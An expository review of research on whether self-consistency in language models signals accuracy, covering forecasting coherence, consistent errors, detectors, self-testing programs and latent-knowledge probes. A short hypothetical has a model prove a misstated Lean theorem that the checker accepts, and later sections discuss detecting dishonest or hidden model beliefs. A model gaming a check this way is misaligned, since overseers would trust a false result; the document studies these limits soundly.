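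The accuracy ranking is uncertain. Of the 105 possible pairs of models, 101 differed clearly in consistency but only 32 in Brier score. Some models' training data extend past the test period of August to December 2025 and may include the outcomes. A model that had memorized the outcomes would look both accurate and consistent, though this is unlikely to explain much because the company names were missing.

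*Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026) tested seven newer models on invented cases with known probabilities. In one, three sources report on whether a textile plant will close, and the model has to infer how reliable they are from their track records. The correct chance of closure is 31%. One of the sources has a 26% chance of being careful. If it is careful, the plant has an 11% chance of closing; if it is careless, the chance is 37%. Weighting these two figures by the likelihood of each case gives the overall 31%. Potash asked for each number in a separate session, then compared the model's direct answer for the chance of closure with the weighted average of its other answers.

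Potash's published averages imply a rank correlation of about 0.85 between a model's inconsistency, measured by the weighted-average rule, and its error. Paleka and colleagues found almost no relationship using the same rule, with correlations of 0.20 and −0.11. One likely reason for the difference is that Potash's prompt contains everything a model needs, so careful reasoning produces both consistency and accuracy, as in the stock test. Even so, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3 were equally inconsistent on average, but Gemini's answers were almost twice as far from the truth.

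### Ranking models and judging an answer

All of these correlations compare one model with another, so they can't show whether a contradiction makes a particular forecast less trustworthy, which is what a person with a single forecast needs to know.

Potash compared answers within each model and found that those with larger contradictions had larger errors in all seven models, with rank correlations between 0.40 and 0.62. Direct answers in badly contradictory sets were off by 2.2 to 4.8 times as much as direct answers in consistent sets. Potash points out that part of this relationship is unavoidable, because a contradiction of a given size requires errors of at least a certain size.

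Models differed in which of the two conflicting estimates was usually more accurate. When Gemini 3.8 Flash contradicted itself badly, the weighted average was closer to the truth in 64% of 25 cases. For Claude Haiku 5.5, it was closer in only 28% of 32 cases. A user would have to test each model on questions with known answers to learn which estimate to believe.

Yuan and colleagues show what happens when someone removes the contradictions without knowing which forecast is at fault. Their starting point was the GPT-5.1 forecaster that, as described earlier, often broke the rules for opposites and sets of outcomes. They compared several ways of correcting it, including these three:

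| Correction | Contradictions between opposites and between outcomes | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Average ten runs of each question | down 42% | 6.6% better |
| Adjust the forecasts by a formula until they are consistent | down 100% | 2.8% better |
| Have a language model reconcile them, without special training | down 100% | 4.0% worse |

The least consistent of the three forecasters was the most accurate.

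Their small example shows why. A forecaster gives a candidate a 40% chance of winning by at least 1% of the vote and a 50% chance of winning by at least 5%. These can't both be right. The smallest correction sets both to 45%. If the true chances are 50% and 40%, the correction improves both forecasts. If they are 40% and 30%, the first forecast was right and the correction makes it worse.

### Questions that resolve in 2028

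Paleka and colleagues also released 3,000 sets of related questions, built from 900 questions about events up to 2028, to test long-term forecasts before anyone knows the outcomes. They ran GPT-4o on these sets.

Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, trained a small model to forecast using about 50,000 questions from news articles, and tested it with these long-term checks. The training rewarded correct answers and well-judged probabilities, but not consistency. The model became more accurate on new questions and more consistent on the long-term ones. This supports the idea that better forecasting skill leads to more consistency, but it doesn't show that a more consistent model will forecast better.

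The correlations reported so far come from events within days or months, so we don't yet know whether the link holds over several years. Contradictions seem more common over longer periods. When Andrews and Sarkar asked GPT-OSS-120B about a single day's return two, five or ten years ahead, the average profit was 0.007 to 0.008, more than three times the average for the next day.

### The study that found no relation

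Raj, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *Semantic Consistency for Assuring Reliability of Large Language Models*, concluded that consistency and accuracy are independent. They tested eight models, all now old, on four rewordings of each of the 817 questions in *TruthfulQA* (2021), the benchmark about popular misconceptions that Faghih and colleagues also used.

The evidence is weaker than the conclusion. The published correlations cover a single model, a version of GPT-3. The study also measured how closely answers resembled a correct answer, instead of grading them as right or wrong. It did this once by counting shared words and once with a model trained to judge similarity. But the false statement "People use 10% of their brain" closely resembles the true statement "People use 100% of their brain". The two accuracy measures had a correlation of only 0.41 with each other. One of them had a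 moderate correlation of 0.44 with the study's main consistency measure, close to the overall 0.49 that Paleka and colleagues found on news questions.

The full results of Raj and colleagues imply that, across the eight models, the more consistent ones tended to have lower accuracy scores, with a rank correlation of about −0.8 for one accuracy measure and −0.7 for the other. OPT-125M, a tiny model, scored 4 out of 100 for consistency and 48 for accuracy, while the version of GPT-3 scored 54 and 44. OPT-125M is unlikely to really be more accurate than GPT-3, so flaws in the accuracy measure probably explain much of the negative correlation.

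The choice of questions may also have contributed. *TruthfulQA* found that larger models were less truthful on its questions, and Raj and colleagues found that larger models tended to be more consistent. On questions chosen because they have popular wrong answers, a more consistent model may simply have learned those answers more thoroughly.

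## Which errors do consistency checks miss?

Consistency checks miss errors that a model repeats however the question is asked. In recent models, these may be most of the errors. Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026), in *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, gave GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.5 three altered versions of each financial question. About 60% of the models' wrong answers stayed the same when the questions were altered. A second model would catch some such errors, but strong models make many of the same mistakes.

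Some of the studies below repeated the same question and others changed it, so their numbers aren't interchangeable.

### Repeating the same question

In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) kept the wording of each question fixed, so a model's answers could differ only through random sampling. They put science and trivia questions to nine models from the Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families, with 1 to 72 billion parameters, and recorded each model's most probable answer. When that answer was wrong, they sampled 15 more. They counted the error as consistent only if all 16 answers meant the same thing.

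Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but the number of consistent errors stayed level or rose slightly. Resampling therefore exposes a smaller share of a large model's errors than of a small one's. The larger models may have corrected some of the smaller models' consistent errors while settling on wrong answers that the smaller models gave only some of the time. Larger models may also just vary less at the fairly low randomness setting (a temperature of 0.5) that the researchers used.

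How often a model repeats an error across samples depends on the model, the questions and what counts as a repeated error. *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that Llama 3 8B gave identical outputs in all ten samples for about 12% of its errors on a reading test. In *The Alignment Paradox* (2026), over 68% of one class of confident errors persisted across ten samples.

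Tan and colleagues then tested whether existing detectors could find consistent errors. One was semantic entropy, which measures disagreement among samples. In its simplest form, the tester groups the sampled answers by meaning and calculates

entropy = −Σ pₖ ln pₖ,

where pₖ is the share of samples in group k. Ten answers with the same meaning give an entropy of 0, and a 7–3 split gives 0.61. A higher number makes the answer more suspect.

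These are the AUROC scores for Llama 3.1 8B on the science questions, where 0.5 is guessing:

| Detector | Inconsistent errors | Consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| Probability of the words in the answer | 0.82 | 0.63 |
| The model's own judgement | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| Classifier trained on the model's internal state | 0.92 | 0.79 |

Semantic entropy fell to 0.46 almost entirely because of how the researchers chose the errors. They selected errors where all the samples agreed, so a method based on disagreement could not detect them. It can score worse than guessing because some right answers vary between samples, which makes them appear more suspect than the consistent errors. Across the four models and two sets of questions in this part of the study, semantic entropy scored between 0.36 and 0.54 on consistent errors.

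In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) aimed their method at arbitrary errors. For example, when asked what the cancer drug sotorasib targets, a model sometimes names the right variant of a protein and sometimes the wrong one. They explicitly excluded errors that a model repeats because it learned a misconception or reasons badly in a systematic way.

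The researchers also showed the model its answer, asked whether it was true and measured the probability it gave to "true". The score for this self-judgement fell from 0.76 to 0.63. This fall is more informative because the definition did not guarantee it. The errors that resampling misses are therefore also harder for the model to recognise. But 0.63 is still better than guessing, and Qwen 2.5 7B reached 0.75 on the trivia questions, so a quick self-review found some errors that resampling could not.

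### Why the samples agree

A model's samples can often agree even when the model is wrong about half the time. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) analysed answers that 53 participants in a graduate course had collected from three sizes of GPT-4.1, with 50 samples per question. On GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, at least 80% of the largest model's samples agreed in 77% of cases. The majority answer was wrong in 48% of those cases, compared with 52% of all cases. Trusting only the high-agreement answers would have raised accuracy by just four percentage points.

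Some of that agreement reflected the position of the chosen option rather than its content. Ding shuffled the answer options of 48 questions twice and sampled new answers each time. GPT-4.1's majority answer had the same content in all three orders for only 56% of the questions. Checking whether answers stay the same when the options are reordered would therefore expose contradictions that repeating the question doesn't reveal.

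*Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* (Zhang, Tang et al., 2026) uses the same data to examine why samples agree on a wrong answer. The simplest explanation is that the model has a fixed probability of giving each possible answer to a question. If it gives one wrong answer 90% of the time, most samples will agree without influencing one another.

To test this, they took each batch of 50 samples in which a wrong answer came top, and measured the share of samples that gave it. They used other batches for the same question to estimate how often the model chose each answer. Then they simulated batches of independent samples with those frequencies, again keeping only those in which a wrong answer came top. Their main result is the ratio

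coverage = average agreement in simulated wrong batches ÷ average agreement in real wrong batches.

(Both averages are rescaled first, but the scaling cancels.) A coverage of 1 means a fixed preference for each question accounts for all the agreement. For GPT-4.1 on GPQA, the coverage was 0.92. The published figures imply that the winning wrong answer took about 87% of the real samples and 79% of the simulated ones.

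Across the three sizes of GPT-4.1, coverage was 0.81 to 0.93 on GPQA and 0.59 to 0.78 on AIME, a maths competition whose answers are whole numbers. The researchers also collected new samples from five open-weight models, using one fixed prompt. Coverage for these samples was between 1.00 and 1.06 in all ten combinations of model and benchmark.

They leave open why GPT-4.1 differs, because the models and the sampling procedure changed together. The prompts seem the most likely reason. Each course participant wrote their own, so preferences estimated from one person's batch may not match those from another's. When Zhang, Tang and colleagues allowed preferences to vary between batches, the simulation produced more than enough agreement to close the gap on AIME. The procedure nearly guarantees the result for the open-weight models. Separate samples from the same model with the same prompt are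 independent draws, so apart from technical faults, only the model's preferences can make them agree.

The decomposition clarifies what resampling measures, though it can't explain where a preference for a wrong answer comes from. Suppose a model gives a wrong answer with 98% probability. Fifteen samples will all give that answer 74% of the time. Fifty samples will usually include at least one different answer, but the same would happen if the model gave the right answer with 98% probability. More samples measure the model's preference more precisely, but they don't test whether the preferred answer is correct.

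### Changing the question in ten ways

Zhang, Gondara and Novikova did change the question. They took 200 questions from each of four sets. Three contain multiple-choice questions from professional exams for financial and market analysts, and the fourth, FinQA, asks for calculations from financial tables. They altered each question in up to ten ways and made three versions of each alteration:

- **The answer options:** changing their order, relabelling them (X, Y, Z instead of A, B, C) or rewording the wrong ones.
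- **The wording:** paraphrasing the question, translating it into another language, swapping interchangeable conditions or negating it.
- **The surrounding text:** adding true context, adding irrelevant text or varying the instructions on how to reason.

Each observation combines one question, one kind of change and one test set-up. The researchers scored the agreement among the four answers (one original and three variants) from 0 to 1 and treated 0.8 or more as consistent. If a tester flagged everything below 0.8, their totals would give this detector:

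| | Original answer wrong | Original answer right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Flagged** | 801 | 1,577 | 2,378 |
| **Passed** | 1,213 | 19,579 | 20,792 |
| **Total** | 2,014 | 21,156 | 23,170 |

The detector catches 801 of the 2,014 errors, or 40%. Discarding every flagged answer would lower the error rate from 8.7% to 5.8%, which is still two-thirds of the original rate. The flags are informative, since 34% of the flagged answers were wrong.

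Most of the 1,577 flagged right answers were flagged because of a real error, usually in the answer to an altered question, as in the tests by Cho and colleagues. A tester measuring the model's reliability would want to count these cases. But a user who only wants to know whether to trust the original answer would discard two right answers for every wrong one.

The 40% also understates what the ten changes could do together. A wrong original answer can appear in the table up to ten times, once for each kind of change, and a translation might expose an error that a paraphrase misses. A tester who applied every change would catch more errors but also flag more right answers.

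The share of errors that passed ranged from 48% on the easiest exam to 83% on FinQA. Some of these errors may be faults in the answer key. If the key is wrong, a model that gives the right answer every time will look consistently wrong. Ding found a few GPQA questions that seemed ambiguous or mislabelled. With models that are right over 90% of the time, even a few wrong keys could make up a noticeable share of the apparent errors. This is less of a worry for the exam questions, which professionals had validated.

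### What did the score count as consistent?

Zhang, Gondara and Novikova present two further results as evidence that consistent errors are deeply fixed, and both seem to follow largely from the scoring. For multiple-choice questions, the score is

consistency = 1 − H / ln n,

where H is the entropy of the answers and n is their number, here four. If three answers agree and one differs, the score is 0.59, and no other split scores higher. Any threshold between 0.6 and 1 therefore requires all four answers to agree. The researchers found that the rate of consistent errors barely changed in this range and called it a structural property of the models, but for most of their questions it could not have changed.

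They also report that 77.7% of the consistent errors (942 of 1,213) showed "complete answer collapse", meaning identical wrong answers every time. The three multiple-choice sets contributed exactly 942 consistent errors, and FinQA contributed the other 271. The 77.7% therefore appears to be the share of consistent errors that came from multiple-choice questions, where the threshold already required identical answers.

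Their treatment of negation has a more basic problem. A question and its negation have different right answers, so a check should flag a model that answers both the same way. But the score is higher when the answers agree. If it compares the answers without adjusting for the negation, a model that picks A for the original and correctly switches to B for all three negated versions scores 0.59 and gets flagged, while a model that ignores the word "not" and picks A four times scores 1 and passes.

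The researchers say they compare answers in a "canonical frame", but they don't explain how this works for negation. They also say the negation errors may come from a failure to notice the inversion, which suggests that the score may have the rule backwards. The results don't settle whether it does. Only 0.2% of Claude Opus 4.5's negation observations counted as consistent errors, as you'd expect if correct switches lowered the score. GPT-5.5's figure was 6.3%, close to its rates for the other changes.

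If the rule is backwards, the 40% would probably change little. Only 42 of the 1,213 missed errors involve negation, and counting them as caught would raise the share to 42%, although some of the 801 catches would then be spurious. The effect on the right answers could be much larger. The published rates imply over a thousand negation observations, so a large part of the 1,577 flagged right answers could be correct switches, which would be false alarms after all.

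More variants would also catch more errors. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) asked each question in up to 30 paraphrases and separated the errors that at least one paraphrase corrected from those that none corrected. Labels based on about ten paraphrases largely matched those based on all 30, so three may be too few. (They call the errors that no paraphrase corrects "confabulations", whereas Farquhar and colleagues use that word for arbitrary errors, which are nearly the opposite.) A consistency check can still catch an error that no paraphrase corrects if the model gives different wrong answers.

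### Would a second model notice?

Tan and colleagues' results suggest that a second model could help detect some consistent errors. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen 2.5 14B made a consistent error. But Zhang, Gondara and Novikova concluded that combining models does not detect consistent errors. They compared GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 on 4,264 shared observations. Both models were consistently wrong on 159 of these, 3.5 times the roughly 45 expected if their errors were independent.

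That ratio is too low because it compares shared *consistent* errors with the expected number of *all* shared errors. Both models were wrong on 282 observations, consistently or not, which is 6.3 times the expected number. But one question can appear up to ten times, so the 282 observations may come from only a few dozen questions.

A small overlap can still be far above chance. Suppose two models are each consistently wrong on 200 of 10,000 questions. By chance, they would share about four of these errors. If they shared 19, the overlap would be nearly five times the chance level but only 9.5% of each model's consistent errors. Tan and colleagues report no chance level for their 9.6% overlap, so it could also be well above chance.

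The two studies also seem to differ in how much the models really overlap. If GPT-5.5 and Claude were about equally accurate, each was wrong on about 440 of the 4,264 observations, so they shared nearly two-thirds of their errors. Several differences between the studies could explain this:

- Tan and colleagues counted only cases where both models gave the same wrong answer. Zhang, Gondara and Novikova counted cases where both were wrong, whatever they answered.
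- Two strong models are likely to fail on the same questions because those are the hard ones, even if neither has learned anything false.
- A faulty answer key would mark both models wrong together.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), a larger study, avoids the difference in definition by measuring how often two wrong models choose the same wrong option. It compared 71 models on four-option exam questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% expected by chance. More accurate models agreed more often on their mistakes, even when they came from different companies. Checking one model's answer against another's may therefore become less useful as models improve.

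Taking a vote doesn't solve this. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models answered correctly on 98.4% of questions, but the majority was right on only 84.3%, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

However, disagreement between models can still warn of an error, and voting discards some of that information. Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026), in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, tested five models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. When a model's own samples agreed, the other models disagreed with it more if its answer was wrong. A tester can use that disagreement to flag suspect answers, but agreement between models is weaker evidence that an answer is right.

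Tan and colleagues took a different approach and looked inside the second model. They fed it the question and the first model's answer, then recorded its internal state (the numbers it computes while processing text). They trained a small classifier to predict from these numbers whether the answer was wrong, and trained another on the first model's internal state. The detector combines the two scores:

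score = (1 − λ) × score from the first model + λ × score from the second,

with λ chosen to work best on separate validation data. For Llama 3.1 8B's consistent errors on the science questions, adding the second model raised AUROC from 0.79 to 0.87. When the researchers trained the classifiers on trivia and tested them on science, it rose from 0.73 to 0.83.

This detector needs an answer key for training, which a consistency check doesn't. The second model's size also matters a great deal. For the consistent errors of Qwen 2.5 7B on the same questions, the starting score was 0.825, and second models of different sizes gave these results:

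| Second model | Combined AUROC | Improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 0.836 | 0.011 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.845 | 0.020 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 0.869 | 0.044 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.879 | 0.054 |

With Qwen 2.5 72B, the best λ was 1, which means the detector did not use the first model at all. Much of the improvement therefore seems to come from using a stronger model. No stronger model is available to check the strongest one, so the gains from the 3B models are a better guide to how much checking would help find its errors.

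### Where consistent errors come from

Tan and colleagues suggest that consistent errors may come from common misconceptions in the training data or from biases that later training introduced, but didn't test either idea. Farquhar and colleagues also mention systematic failures of reasoning, in which the model applies the same wrong method every time.

The misconception explanation fits *TruthfulQA*'s earlier finding that larger models were less truthful on questions with popular wrong answers. It also fits the errors that models from different companies share, if those models learned from much of the same text. But hard questions and faulty answer keys can also produce shared errors, so they are indirect evidence for this explanation.

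Models would make errors even if their training data contained none. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) argues that if 20% of the birthdays in the data appear only once, a model will get at least 20% of birthdays wrong after its initial training. This probably explains inconsistent errors better than consistent ones, because a model that hasn't learned someone's birthday has little to make it guess the same date each time.

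For consistent errors in calculation, a stable wrong method is a more natural explanation than a popular misconception. If a model reads the wrong row of a company's accounts, paraphrasing the question won't make it read the right one, which could be why FinQA had the highest share of consistent errors.

Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, provides the best-controlled evidence on the effect of reasoning. Two of the tested models, Qwen3 8B and 32B, can answer with or without extended reasoning, so Althoubi could compare each model with itself. Each answered 1,171 maths, science and general exam problems eight times in each mode. Althoubi then measured the chance that two randomly drawn wrong answers to the same problem would match.

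Reasoning raised that chance in all ten comparisons (two models on five sets of problems). For the 8B model on MATH-500, the harder maths problems, it rose from 38% to 51%. Reasoning also made the models more accurate, so the remaining errors could have come from different problems. But when Althoubi compared only problems that had produced at least two wrong answers both with and without reasoning, the increase appeared in all nine comparisons with enough data.

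The model was the same in both modes, so different training data can't explain this. The result fits the idea that reasoning leads a model to use the same wrong method each time. Alternatively, reasoning may remove careless slips, which vary between attempts, and leave systematic mistakes. Althoubi compared only final answers, so the study can't show whether the model repeated the same wrong method.

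Later training may be another cause because it can reinforce an answer the model already favours. Ding suggests that this training may have made GPT-4.1 repeat its answers more often without making them more accurate, but did not test this.

The choice of check depends on what caused the error. A misconception may conflict with something else the model accepts, as in the earlier example of the myth that people use 10% of their brains. A wrong method may produce a contradiction when the tester asks for the same quantity in another way, such as by having the model calculate a company's profit from its costs and then its costs from that profit. But neither kind of error has to produce a contradiction, because false answers can be consistent with each other.

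## When would passing the checks guarantee a correct answer?

Passing guarantees a correct answer only if no wrong answer could pass. On questions of fact, the rules of logic and probability alone can't rule out wrong answers, because false answers can be as consistent with each other as true ones. Tests for some kinds of calculation come close to a guarantee because they relate every answer to one that the tester can work out. No comparable test exists yet for ordinary questions in plain language, so passing is only evidence that an answer is correct. The strength of that evidence depends on how often wrong answers also pass.

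### Consistent and wrong

The forecaster that answers 50% to every question passes the negation and rewording checks but fails some others. A tester might therefore hope that a long enough list of checks would expose every bad forecaster.

But suppose a model dates every event in history ten years too late. It says the Second World War started in 1949 and ended in 1955. Its answers about which event came first, how long each war lasted and how old people were when they died all fit together, even though every date is wrong. If the model has today's date right, a tester could expose the mistake by asking how many years ago the war ended. That check works because it connects the wrong dates to a correct one.

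The same problem affects forecasts. Paleka and colleagues require each of their rules to hold for every feasible set of outcomes. Suppose Argentina wins the World Cup, but a model was certain that Brazil would win and answered every related question to match. Its forecasts describe a feasible set of outcomes, so they satisfy all the rules, and the checks can't show that they are wrong.

Fluri and colleagues suggest that consistency tests could help to detect dishonest answers, assuming that it is easier to be consistent when telling the truth. That is plausible for a liar who has to invent a new detail for each question, but a model that has learned something false can answer consistently without inventing anything.

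### What coherence guarantees a forecaster

Contradictions always make forecasts less accurate. The mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved this for squared errors in 1974. The philosopher James Joyce used the idea in *A Nonpragmatic Vindication of Probabilism* (1998) to argue that beliefs should obey the laws of probability for the sake of accuracy, whether or not anyone bets on them. *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules* (Predd, Osherson and colleagues, 2007) extended the theorem to a broad class of scores.

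A set of forecasts is coherent if a single assignment of probabilities to the possible outcomes could produce all of them. For any incoherent set, some coherent set has a smaller total error whatever the outcome. Every alternative to a coherent set has a larger total error for at least one outcome.

Here are three pairs of forecasts for an event A and its opposite:

| Forecasts for A and not-A | Total squared error if A happens | If A doesn't happen |
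|---|---|---|
| 60% and 60% | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| 50% and 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 90% and 10% | 0.02 | 1.62 |

Replacing the first pair with the second reduces the error by 0.02 whether or not A happens. The third pair is also coherent, but if A doesn't happen, its error is three times that of the contradictory pair.

The proof is easiest to see by plotting each pair of forecasts as a point in a square. The two possible outcomes are the corners (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the coherent pairs lie on the diagonal between them. The nearest coherent pair to (0.6, 0.6) is (0.5, 0.5), and the line joining these two points meets the diagonal at a right angle. By Pythagoras' theorem, the squared distance from either outcome to the original forecasts (0.52) is the squared distance from that outcome to the coherent pair (0.50) plus the squared distance between the two pairs (0.02).

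For larger sets of forecasts, let f be the original set, g the nearest coherent set and v the outcome, written as ones and zeros. Then

|v − g|² ≤ |v − f|² − |g − f|².

The error therefore falls by at least |g − f|², the squared size of the correction. The formula does not limit |v − g|², the error that remains.

Predd and colleagues give an example with the same structure as the World Cup rule. A forecaster gives 95% to one event and 55% to a second event that must happen if the first does. The nearest coherent pair is 75% for both, and switching to it is guaranteed to reduce the total squared error by at least 0.2² + 0.2² = 0.08. If neither event happens, the error falls from 1.205 to 1.125, so the corrected forecasts are still very poor.

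The guarantee also depends on how the forecasts are scored. With absolute error instead of squared error, 60% and 60% would total 1.0, the same as 50% and 50%. Predd and colleagues require a "proper" score, on which forecasters expect to do best by announcing the probability they believe. Someone who believes 60% but announces 65% expects a slightly higher squared error (0.2425 instead of 0.24) but a lower absolute error (0.47 instead of 0.48). Paleka and colleagues measure contradictions by trading profit, which is the same kind of guaranteed gain, with a logarithmic score.

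The theorem applies to the total error of the set, so an individual forecast can still get worse. Suppose the forecasts for A and not-A are both 60%, and A happens. Lowering both to 50% raises the squared error for A from 0.16 to 0.25 and reduces the error for not-A from 0.36 to 0.25. The total falls by 0.02, but a person who only wanted to know about A now has a worse forecast.

Making forecasts coherent also doesn't always make them more accurate. Someone who gave 60% to both A and not-A could remove the contradiction by switching to 90% and 10%, but would do much worse if A didn't happen. This may partly explain why, in Yuan and colleagues' experiment, forecasts became less accurate when a language model reconciled them and more accurate when a formula adjusted them.

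If two coherent forecasters give different forecasts, each will have the smaller error under some outcome, so the theorem gives no basis for choosing between them.

### Programs that test themselves

Computer scientists have a stronger result for certain calculations. In the early 1990s, Manuel Blum, Michael Luby and Ronitt Rubinfeld found a way to test a program using only its own answers and then correct the remaining mistakes. Warmbrand (2003) explains in *A Guide to Self-Testing/Correcting Pairs* that they wanted to avoid relying on a second program, which might contain the same mistake as the first.

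Suppose a program should multiply a number by 3 and keep only the last three digits, so that 400 becomes 200. If f is the correct function, then f(x) + f(y) = f(x + y) for any x and y, as long as sums also keep only their last three digits. For example, f(400) + f(700) = 200 + 100 = 300. The sum 400 + 700 becomes 100, and f(100) is also 300. The tester picks x and y at random, runs the program on x, y and x + y, and checks whether the first two outputs add up to the third. Functions that satisfy the rule for every x and y are called linear.

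*Analysis of Boolean Functions* (O'Donnell and Tan, 2012) proves an exact version for functions that turn a string of zeros and ones into a single zero or one. If a program for such a function passes a random linearity test with probability at least 1 − ε, it agrees with some linear function on at least a fraction 1 − ε of inputs. A tester who sees no failures in 300 random tests can be about 95% confident that the failure rate is below 1%, and so that the program matches a linear function on over 99% of inputs. The number of tests needed is the same whether there are a thousand possible inputs or a trillion.

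*A Theory for Probabilistic Polynomial-Time Reasoning* (2026) restates the result with both a lower and an upper bound on the failure rate. The rate is at least the share of inputs on which the program departs from the nearest linear function and, because each test uses three answers, at most three times that share. A failure rate of 1% therefore means that the share is between a third of 1% and 1%. Rewording checks, as described earlier, provide no such upper limit.

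Still, a program that multiplies by 2 passes the test every time, since 2x + 2y = 2(x + y). If the user wanted 3x, the program is wrong on every input except zero. Passing the test shows that the program is close to some linear function, but not which one, and O'Donnell and Tan count 2ⁿ linear functions for strings of length n.

Warmbrand describes a further check that settles this, the "neighbour test", which for multiplication by 3 requires f(x + 1) = f(x) + 3. The program that doubles its input fails immediately, because its output increases by 2 at each step. Checking the step at many random values of x is safer than checking only f(1), because a faulty program might happen to be right at 1.

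Devadas and Rubinfeld (2014), in *A Self-Tester for Linear Functions over the Integers*, use a different check for whole numbers, choosing pairs of inputs that add up to a power of two because a computer can easily multiply powers of two. For example, 300 and 724 add up to 1,024, so the program's two answers should add up to 3 × 1,024, or 3,072. The doubling program's answers add up to 2,048, so it fails. It would pass another of their tests, which accepts any linear function. They prove that about 800 rounds of testing give at least a 75% chance of catching a program that is wrong on an eighth of its inputs, however large the range of inputs.

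In both cases, the tester has to know a small piece of the right answer, which the linear rule then extends to all the unchecked inputs.

### Correcting an answer with random shifts

A program that passes the checks may still be wrong on the input the user cares about. Suppose the program is right on at least four-fifths of inputs but wrong at 40, where it should return 120. The user picks a random number, say 700, and splits 40 into 700 and 340, which add up to 1,040, or 40 when only the last three digits are kept. The program returns 100 for 700 and 20 for 340, and the user adds these to get the right answer, 120, without running the program on 40.

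Each half of the split is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 999. The chance that the program is wrong on a given half is at most one in five, so it is right on both halves at least three times in five. If the user repeats this 101 times with fresh random numbers and takes the most common result, the chance that this result is right is about 98% or more.

The method works because the random inputs are unrelated to the original one, so an error at 40 doesn't make errors at 700 and 340 any more likely. *Some Applications of Coding Theory in Computational Complexity* describes an extension of the method to any function that a low-degree polynomial can express, including some that are very hard to compute.

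Rewording a question doesn't have this property. All the rewordings concern the same fact, so a model that has the fact wrong will probably get most of them wrong. This helps explain why taking the majority answer across wordings left GPT-4.1's score on SimpleQA almost unchanged. To copy the method of random shifts, a tester would need to work out a country's capital from a model's answers to randomly chosen questions about other things. Nobody seems to know how to do that for ordinary facts.

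The guarantee also applies only if the program gives the same answer to an input no matter what else the tester has asked. The tester therefore has to ask a language model each question in a separate chat.

### What a proof checker establishes

In mathematics, passing a check can guarantee that a proof is correct. A proof checker such as Lean reads a theorem and a proof in a formal language and checks whether each step follows from the axioms and the earlier steps. The person running it doesn't need to know in advance whether the theorem is true.

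If Lean accepts a proof, the theorem follows from the axioms, unless the checker has a bug. If Lean rejects the proof, the theorem may still be true, because the proof may just have a gap. This is the reverse of a consistency check, where only a failure proves something.

However, an accepted proof guarantees only the theorem as written. In Lean, subtraction on natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on) stops at zero, so 3 − 5 equals 0. Suppose a model has to prove that no company on a list made a loss. It defines profit as revenue minus costs, using natural numbers, and proves that every profit is at least zero. Lean will accept this even if every company lost money. A person has to read the theorem and its definitions to notice that they don't express the intended claim.

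Proofs that a program is correct have a similar limit. Warmbrand points out that they don't ensure the program will run correctly on faulty hardware. He also notes that they are nearly always far more complex than the programs themselves, which was one reason to look for self-testing.

### Looking for truth inside a model

Researchers have also tried to use consistency to find knowledge stored in a model, even when its answers are wrong. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) reasoned that if a model represents truth internally, that representation should obey the negation rule, and that few of the model's other internal representations would.

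Their method, contrast-consistent search, turns each question into two texts. "Are cats mammals?" appears once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No". The researchers record the model's activations (its internal state) for each version. They subtract the average for all the "Yes" texts from each "Yes" text, and do the same for "No", to remove the effect of the word itself. Then they train a probe, a small formula that converts the activations into a probability that the text is true. If p⁺ and p⁻ are the probabilities for the two versions, training tries to minimize the average of

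(p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².

The first term is the negation rule. A probe that always gave 50% would satisfy it perfectly, so Burns and colleagues added the second term, which rewards the probe for confidently rejecting one of the two answers.

Across five language models and ten sets of questions, the probe was right 71.2% of the time, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers after an adjustment for bias towards one option. A probe trained with an answer key reached 83.7%. The researchers also tried to mislead the models by starting the prompt with wrongly answered questions. This lowered the accuracy of one model, UnifiedQA, from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the probe stayed above 80%.

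But a probe could satisfy the same rules by calling every true answer false and every false answer true. This is the same problem as with 2x and 3x. Burns and colleagues scored both labellings and kept the more accurate one, which requires an answer key. They also describe a way to choose between the two without an answer key, using statements joined by "and", but didn't use it for these results.

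Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that the ambiguity extends to any yes-or-no property of a question, such as whether it contains an even number of letters. If a probe outputs p⁺ = 1 and p⁻ = 0 when the number is even, and the reverse when it is odd, both terms are exactly zero and the probe gets a perfect score. They also proved that anyone can convert an existing probe into one that follows any chosen property without changing its score (on a slightly corrected version of the formula).

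The proof doesn't show that training would ever produce such a probe, or that a simple formula could extract the number of letters from the activations. Farquhar and colleagues addressed that gap by asking the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla to judge whether film reviews were positive, with either "Banana" or "Shed" added at random to the end of each prompt. The probes' accuracy on the reviews fell to chance (50%), and many of them predicted the added word perfectly.

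In a more realistic test, a character called Alice stated an opinion of each review. The probes learned Alice's opinion instead of whether the review was positive. In a third test, on classifying topics, the prompt described Alice's general views but not her answer to each question. Almost half of the probes still learned her opinion on the texts that her views affected.

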